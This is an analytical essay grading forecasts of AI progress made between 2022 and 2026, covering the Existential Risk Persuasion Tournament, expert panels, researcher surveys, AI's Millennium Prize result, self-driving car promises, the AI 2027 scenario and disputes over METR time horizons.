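### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, many of them on a particular danger such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of discussion, with incentives for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They made their last changes on 31 October,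 a month before ChatGPT's release. Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH was already four months old, so anyone who followed AI could have learned from the earlier miss.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows how much probability each group had given to four AI results that then occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
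|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, which earns a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. Experts had given it an 8.6% chance, which scores 0.84.

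Four such misses are harder to attribute to bad luck than one. The superforecasters gave the least likely of the four results a 2.3% chance, so their implied chance of getting all four can't be higher than that, however closely the results are linked. For the experts, the corresponding limit is 8.6%. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, but they aren't independent, because better language models helped with all of them.

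The same people made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air, the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes a year from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts, but the machines captured about 10,000.

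The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did on all six of these questions, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Over all the short-run questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters seem to have been cautious about everything, not just AI. The tournament is useful evidence for warnings that AI will surprise us, but it doesn't support the broader claim that experts always underestimate technology.

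Individual forecasters also failed to beat either of the Institute's simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend line either. Many of the questions favored the rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For example, a rule that predicts no nuclear attack this year will nearly always be right. The rules' success across 38 questions on many subjects is therefore weak evidence of how well a trend line would do on questions about AI alone.

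The Institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions held different views about the long run. If the most accurate had also been the most worried about human extinction, their worry would deserve extra weight. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This may be because 38 questions are too few, or because predicting the price of hydrogen takes different skills from judging whether humanity will survive the century. Either way, the results don't support the claim that better forecasters fear AI more or less than others do.

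The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, close to the odds each group gave for Olympiad gold.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Most participants in the 2022 tournament didn't work on AI, and they had to forecast three years ahead, which is a long time in the field. A later survey by AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter on AI, asked people who followed the subject closely to predict where things would stand at the end of 2025, about a year ahead. AI Digest, the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, analysed the answers together.

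The 421 forecasters came mostly through the newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They were therefore far from typical, and most experts would have called them too excited about AI. Their 2030 date is also hard to interpret, because Epoch AI quotes the definition that covers every task, while AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the survey as asking only about cognitive tasks.

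| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
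| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good by the standards of this field. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. If the forecasts erred in one direction, they underestimated progress, since they were 20 points too low on Cybench and almost 13 too low on OSWorld, but only 7 too high on SWE-bench. The published RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and it might also have been higher if anyone had tested the best models of December 2025.

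The FrontierMath forecast looks more skilful than it was. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The combined median was 40% because it mixed two groups that had missed in opposite directions. With a different number of early answers, it could easily have been 30% or 45%.

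The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the organizers gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year. Many forecasters doubled or tripled the starting figure, but revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, so even tripling the corrected figure, to $19.2 billion, would have been too low. Even people who expected HLMI by 2030 hadn't expected customers to spend that much so soon.

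However, the forecasters expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem to rise more than fourfold, but it rose by less than half. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters just picked a small round number. OpenAI also raised its rating of the biological risks from its models sooner than the forecasters expected.

Some forecasters also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. For revenue, only 58% did. These percentages are weak evidence about calibration, because everyone who forecast revenue faced the same outcome. If revenue had grown more slowly that year, most of the same ranges would have contained it.

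The forecasters' good record on benchmarks does not show that their dates for HLMI deserve trust. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was well within chance. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about whether a machine with those scores is nearly able to do a researcher's job, because one of them may think the job consists mostly of things that no benchmark measures.

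The tournament's forecasters gave low odds to the AI benchmark results that occurred, while the AI Digest group's forecasts came close. We can't tell why the second group did better. It knew more about AI, forecast over a shorter period, and had already seen ChatGPT and its successors, and any of these could explain the difference.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a fixed panel the same kinds of question every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the first three rounds. They recruited 339 experts whom a government might plausibly consult, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at the leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answered the same questions. For most quantities, each person gave a median, plus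 lower and upper figures to show how unsure they were.

The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. Todd reports that the record rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. It passed the median expert's forecast about four years early.

In another round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the time horizon AI would reach on software tasks at 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel had allowed more than eight months for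 a doubling that appeared in METR's results in less than three weeks. Part of this was timing, since the record jumps when a company releases a model. But a record can't fall, so the public's median was already too low with more than seven months left. Todd had predicted about 6 hours by December, and in October he thought he was on track.

As with the 2022 researcher survey, overestimates take longer to expose than underestimates. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, for instance, and if the true figure turns out to be 10%, we won't know for four years. So the panel's long-range misses known in 2026 are almost bound to be underestimates, even if the panel has no bias.

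At least one apparent underestimate may have overestimated AI's growth. Todd says that most panelists expected generative AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues had shown their respondents a starting value of 2% of American work hours, from an early version of another study. A later version of that study implied about 4.1% for November 2024. If the 5.7% comes from the same series, the respondents expected AI's share to double in a little over a year, but it grew by about 40%. In that case, their forecast was too low only because they started from the wrong number.

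The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. AI solved one of the problems in September 2026. A 60% forecast therefore earns a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable but doesn't reflect that the event happened 14 years before the deadline.

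To estimate how surprised the panel should have been, we can assume that the chance was the same every year. A 60% chance over about 15 years is then about 6% a year, because 0.94¹⁵ ≈ 0.4. The cumulative chance by September 2026 would have been only about 7%. Most experts probably thought later years were likelier, which would make the figure lower still. Todd gave a 7% chance for the end of 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off".

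Readers of the first report found a flaw in another widely repeated figure. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. But they had asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched the world. The answers were forecasts of vote shares, and no one can recover the panel's probabilities from them. An expert who expected 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" may have been certain that progress wouldn't be rapid, just as someone who expects a candidate to win 23% of the vote may be certain that she will lose. The Institute accepted the criticism and changed its report. In the spring of 2026, it asked instead for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, which can be scored.

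By that round, superforecasters had come to expect some AI milestones sooner than the experts did. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, against 2030 for the experts. Assuming the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI has arrived, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as the experts had. Superforecasters were the group that gave the lowest odds to AI's successes in the 2022 tournament, and they were now revising their views the most, which is evidence against any warning that assumes cautious forecasters never learn.

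### The researcher surveys of 2023 and 2024

AI researchers had also changed their minds since 2022, at least about the distant future. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading venues, offering each $50, and received 2,778 responses from about 15% of those they reached. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the summer of 2022. The date had hardly moved in the six years before 2022.

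The answers about particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, respondents expected 21 sooner than the 2022 group had and 11 later, and on average the dates moved earlier by only one year. If researchers had studied each step toward HLMI and found that it would come a year sooner, they would have had little reason for the 13-year shift in the date for all tasks together. It seems more likely that ChatGPT had changed the respondents' general impression of AI. Only 7.6% of them said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive.

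They also still gave different dates for two questions that are almost the same. Their date for when machines could do every occupation had moved 48 years earlier, to 2116, but that was still almost 70 years after their date for every task.

The people who answer these surveys may differ from those who don't. Sarma and colleagues warn that enthusiasts for the field may be overrepresented. Grace and colleagues found little sign of a strong bias, but the share of people working in industry was only about 60% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. By 2023 companies were training most of the leading models, so the survey may have missed some of the people best placed to foresee AI progress.

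In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added a new task, asking when an AI could take a list of famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". Respondents placed this after HLMI, which means they expected machines to do everything that people do, better and more cheaply, before a machine solved one famous problem. This order shows how remote the task seemed. It isn't quite a contradiction, because people had been failing at these problems for decades, so a machine could beat every human worker and still fail to solve one.

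AI Impacts' *FAQ* confirms that Grace ran the survey again in 2024. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers answered that December, and the median date they gave for solving such a problem was about 2054.

### What AI had proved by late 2026

AI took 21 months to solve a Millennium Prize problem. The solution came from OpenAI in September 2026 and concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late, a larger miss than the one on the Putnam exam. Grace and colleagues call a task feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, so this one may have been feasible some months before it was done, which would make the miss slightly larger.

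The task allows no human input beyond the list, so a strict judge might ask how much the system had. The answer could change the exact date on which AI met the milestone, but it could hardly make the forecast accurate. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. A system that needed close guidance from a specialist on each one would not have solved them so quickly.

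Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses after OpenAI announced a large set of these solutions on 6 October. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one result, Quasi-Riemann, was "complete science fiction". It is a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Roman Sauer recognized his own work in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be less alike. The solutions drew on a favourite trick of his and two papers that rely on it. The trick comes from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics, and replaces a curved space with a different kind of object that is easier to measure. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

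These reactions show that specialists in these problems were surprised too. AI researchers might have misjudged the problems because few of them do research in pure mathematics, but that explanation doesn't apply to Santens and Sauer. However, the site asked for gut feelings within days of the announcement, and people who were stunned had more reason to write in than people who were not. The collection is therefore a good record of how some mathematicians felt, but it can't reliably show how many had been wrong.

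Mathematicians had already objected by September. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reported a declaration by Fields Medal winners about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field, issued a week after the Millennium problem was solved. If the researchers' forecast dates had been right, mathematicians would have had almost three decades to decide how they wanted to work with such machines.

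Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, argues that the event should count for more than an ordinary missed forecast. He recalls that twenty years ago many computer scientists who thought an AI takeover was a fantasy said they would worry once they saw certain warning signs, such as AI solving the Millennium problems. He complains that people who set such a test tend to replace it with a harder one as soon as a machine passes. We can't check who said what in those conversations, but the surveys recorded the dates and probabilities that respondents gave for the task before the outcome was known, so the respondents can't now claim to have expected it.

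Todd doesn't say what chance the researchers gave to 2026. If we again assume an equal chance each year, a median of 2054 implies about 2.3% a year, or 4% by September 2026. Together with the panel's 7%, this suggests that informed people would have put the odds between 1 in 14 and 1 in 25. Across enough questions, some events that unlikely will happen, but luck is a poor explanation here because forecasters had already missed in the same direction on MATH, the Olympiad, the Putnam exam and FrontierMath.

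Those misses all concern mathematics, however, so they are strong evidence about that subject and much weaker evidence about others. Mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check many answers and proofs without a person's help, and this difference may matter here. Anyone who expects similar progress in nursing or plumbing needs a reason beyond the solution of a Millennium problem.

### Todd's summary of the past 18 months

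Todd, a writer on AI, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026, he compared his and other people's forecasts with what had happened since. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that experts had done somewhat better, and that leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. He suggests that people would have forecast well by assuming that whatever the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

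"A little" too optimistic is a generous description, since a six-month forecast that takes 18 months is off by a factor of three. The error does little harm when it amounts to one year, but at the same rate, an event forecast for five years away would take 15. Todd's rule may work for announcements about the next model, but it gives no reason to accept the leaders' dates for AGI.

His own formal forecasts from August 2025 show a pattern like the one in the AI Digest survey. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which it passed within months. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming-contest problems, he expected 23% by the same date, and AI reached 53% a year early. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both. The other three outcomes were within his ranges, though he now thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies together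 may have been too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd says they reached $100 billion in July.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and he says there have been none. He also rates the scenario *AI 2027* as one of the most accurate forecasts, although events have moved more slowly than it described.

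According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the progress in mathematics, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". His success is a good reason to read Schmidt's next forecast with interest, but one success picked out after the event doesn't show skill.

Todd's summary has a similar weakness, because he chose which forecasts to score and graded his own. He had some incentive to find that AI had moved fast, since critics had called his 2025 article hype. He also had an incentive to make his own forecasts look good, but he reports several bad misses, which makes his account more believable. His headline claim that almost everyone underestimated AI fits the forecasts on mathematics and most of those on revenue. It fits the AI Digest benchmarks less well, and those are a fairer test because the organizers fixed the questions and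 the date in advance.

The exercises since 2022 overlap, so they don't count as separate confirmations. The same institute ran the tournament and the expert panel, and it drew superforecasters for both from a small pool. Todd sits on the panel whose forecasts he scores. FrontierMath appears in the AI Digest survey, the panel and Todd's list, so when its record jumped in 2026, that single development made both the panel and Todd look slow. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, helped write the analysis of the AI Digest survey. These overlaps don't make the results wrong, but a reader who finds the same miss in three reports should check whether they all counted the same event.

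## Looking for cases where AI was slower than forecast

Most of the mistaken forecasts about mathematics underestimated AI, but they were forecasts of test scores and proofs. To check the record fairly, we have to search just as hard for forecasts that AI failed to meet.

### Searching without hand-picking

As with older technologies, grading a whole collection of forecasts is safer than picking cases. Every year jessicata collects predictions about AI on the forum LessWrong and grades the ones whose dates have passed. Of the 11 she graded about 2025, eight overestimated AI progress, one (her own) underestimated it, and two were right or partly right. One of the eight predicted that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, would be 75% by the end of the year, but it was 37.2%.

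As jessicata points out, people who make striking predictions about next year usually expect a lot. The short deadlines add to the bias, since a prediction that something will happen within a year can only turn out right or too fast. Distant survey dates have the opposite bias, so neither kind of collection is enough by itself. One of her readers suggested a program to gather the predictions of about 100 prominent commentators and report how many of each person's errors were too fast and how many too slow.

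A grade of "false" also does not show how large the error was. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and jessicata marked this false. AI solved one about nine months after his deadline. The median forecast of AI researchers asked in December 2024 was about 28 years too late. It makes sense to describe McLau's forecast as fulfilled late, and to keep "wrong" for forecasts that are still unfulfilled many years later or whose reasoning failed.

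### Radiologists and driverless cars

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

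On that narrow reading, his forecast may only be late, but his advice was wrong either way, because training a radiologist takes many years. Hospitals that had followed it in 2016 would now lack all the radiologists who have qualified since.

Carmakers and technology companies made more and firmer promises. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks (2026), a roboticist who has worked in AI for 50 years, reprints 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due, some of them seven years earlier, and by his count none had come true. He has shown the same list in earlier years, so he didn't compile it after seeing all the outcomes.

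Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, told investors in April 2019 that "next year for sure" the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road. In October 2025 he was aiming for 500 in Austin by the end of the year. Brooks reports that by November the aim was to double a fleet of about 30. Musk had also named six more cities for 2025, but Tesla wasn't operating a robotaxi service in any of them when the year ended.

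Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, made smaller promises and kept them. It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025 as planned, bringing its total to five American cities, and aimed for ten by the end of 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets that November, although the company had just paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

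Driverless taxis in some large cities therefore came a few years late. The car that people expected in 2017, one that a family could own and send anywhere without a driver, still doesn't exist. Waymo's cars also sometimes need human help. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but often sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests came faster than the staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

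### A sceptic's dated predictions

Brooks has also kept the longest-running record of sceptical predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Many readers at the time found him very pessimistic, but eight years later he judged that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

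His predictions about robots have held up well. He said that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, and none had when he reviewed his predictions in mid-2026. He gave 2028 as the earliest date for robots that help old people wash and get out of bed, and he knew of no machine that could reliably do either task.

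The form of Brooks's predictions makes his record look better, though. Most of them use "no earlier than", so they can be wrong only if something happens early. A prediction that something won't happen before 2028 stays correct if it happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000 was nearly the opposite, because its predictions could fail only if something happened late. Brooks also gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for his predictions.

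Some of Brooks's grades depend on definitions. In 2018 he wrote that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would not come to a major American city before 2032. At the start of 2025 he conceded that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years before his date. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he argues that this isn't a plain miss because companies had promised cars that needed no human help and did not deliver them. That is a fair way to judge the executives' promises, but Brooks's date was much too late as a forecast of when a passenger could first ride across San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat.

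He also made some predictions that would be wrong if events came later than he expected. He expected the next big thing in AI after deep learning to arrive between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling that prediction, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. He also expected some major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now sees a serious risk that this won't happen in time. His record is good evidence that machines reach streets and homes more slowly than their makers say, but it is little help in judging how fast AI improves at work done entirely on a computer.

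### Deadlines for AI-written code and AI agents

AI forecasts should be easiest to meet in software, which requires no robots or vehicles. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". After six months, jessicata graded this false "in the relevant sense", and her readers disagreed about what that meant. A short script can generate millions of worthless lines, so a share of all the lines in the world means little. One reader thought Amodei meant economically useful code. Another linked to an evaluation that found the claim untrue even inside Anthropic.

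A year later, how far off Amodei's forecast was still depends on the measure. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. His forecast looks a year or two early if judged by how much of the code AI writes, but it was off by much more if judged by how much programming happens without people.

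In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) says the goal was reached on time. The company defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in the research organization. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for such interventions, but OpenAI both wrote it and did the measuring.

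The outcome of another prediction on jessicata's list depends on the measure. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, wrote in 2025 that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours early that year, at a 50% success rate. By that measure, his prediction came true months early. But inside OpenAI, agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October.

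### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known recent forecast of very fast progress. In it, AI takes over all coding by the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, compares its first months with what happened.

They express each result as a pace of progress, where 1 means that events are on the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. For example, the leading company was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and in the scenario its valuation reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, after six months, so the pace was 2/6, or about 0.33.

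| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Time horizon on coding at 80% success | Central model run | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| The same, against the curve on the published graph | Curve drawn in error | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

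In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Counting from April 2025, the scenario had AI taking over coding in 21 months and superintelligence arriving in 33. At 65% of that pace, these would take 32 and 51 months, which moves them to the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and with that adjustment their model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

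In July 2026 they added that a preliminary analysis of newer data put the pace at about 75%. The same simple division then gives August 2027 and the end of 2028.

The choice of average matters as much as the new data. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, where events were mostly on schedule. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* explains in a footnote that it averaged within each category first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got results between 58% and 66%. Averaging all 15 directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters were grading their own work and chose the method that made it look worse, which is a reason to trust them.

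The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research, which came out well behind the scenario's forecast, may be too harsh. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, told a reader that it had lowered its estimate for early 2025 after a later METR study. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year. Much of the apparent delay comes from correcting the starting point, and the speed-up still grew during 2025.

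But in more recent evidence on the same item, METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets as several months ahead of the scenario. Outsiders can't check the finding properly, however. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

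Progress at 65 or 75% of the scenario's pace is slower than forecast, but only by months so far. The scenario's most important claims are about 2027 and are still unresolved.

### Naam's comparison with the companies' own work

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam posed a harder challenge to fast forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that time horizons measured on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. Naam takes a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and estimates the time horizon METR would measure for that model. He compares this with the length of tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark figure is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

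He also gives much larger ratios, of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. These compare each company's internal figure with the benchmark horizon of the best models, which he estimates was 26.7 hours on 1 September. The internal figures work out to tasks of about 12 minutes for agents at OpenAI and 9 minutes for agents at Google, at 80% success. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare the same models on benchmarks and at work, while the larger ones take the benchmark figure from the best models available anywhere.

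OpenAI's data come from a November document, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of the document's success rates, which allow a rough check. METR's method assumes that the log odds of success, the logarithm of p/(1−p), fall by a fixed amount each time task length doubles. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, so their log odds fell from −0.16 to −0.62, or by 0.46 for one doubling. For agents to succeed 80% of the time, which is log odds of 1.39, the length of the two-to-four-hour tasks would have to be halved about 3.4 times. The tasks would then be about ten times shorter than the middle of that band, or 16 minutes long.

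| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hour tasks completed without help | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hour tasks completed without help | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures lie far outside the two bands, so they could easily be off by a factor of two. But 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies, which is consistent with his claim about reliable work at OpenAI.

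His claim about growth is only partly right. At 80% success, the implied task length barely changed between March and October, much as Naam found for June to October. At 50%, it grew 2.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every five months, whereas METR's benchmark horizons had been doubling about every four. OpenAI's agents were getting much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones, and a forecaster who looks at only one success rate will see only one of these trends.

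In his reply to critics, Naam addresses three objections, one of which is that the capabilities index may not be the best measure to convert. If the conversion were off by a factor of two, a ratio of 33 would still be at least 16, so an error of that size can't explain the whole gap.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, for instance because the agent lacks access to a file or the idea doesn't work. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If a fifth of the requests at OpenAI were impossible, no system could succeed 80% of the time, and its horizon at that level would be zero however capable it was. If 15% were impossible, excluding them would double the October figure to about 33 minutes. Nobody outside the company knows the real share.

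Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR's estimate for Anthropic would fit this, as would Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's own AI research. Naam answers in part by calling on Anthropic to publish the kind of data OpenAI has published, and the objection can't be settled until it does.

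The two figures in Naam's ratio probably also measure task length differently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time it would take a newcomer, such as a freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project. An OpenAI researcher might finish in half an hour what would take a newcomer most of a day. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a person who knows the project, this difference accounts for part of the 33-fold gap. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and a factor of 33 is about one and a half orders of magnitude. Naam's figures therefore refute the reading of METR's chart as a measure of office work in general, which METR itself warns against.

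Even within one company, a single horizon doesn't show how much agents' performance varies by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

### Test scores, use in the world and the exceptions

METR has begun to measure the gap in AI performance between clean and messy work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving exponentially on some tasks with checkable answers. But METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical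 arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had clearly sped up on several measures since 2024, but warned that this may not be true of work that is harder to verify. An episode summary from 80,000 Hours, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

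Forecasts of benchmark performance have missed in both directions, sometimes on the same measure within a year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing good arguments for an eight-hour time horizon at 50% success by August of that year. Progress was faster than the historical trend but fell well short of eight hours, which models reached about half a year late. In January 2026, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, though the measurement was very noisy, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours.

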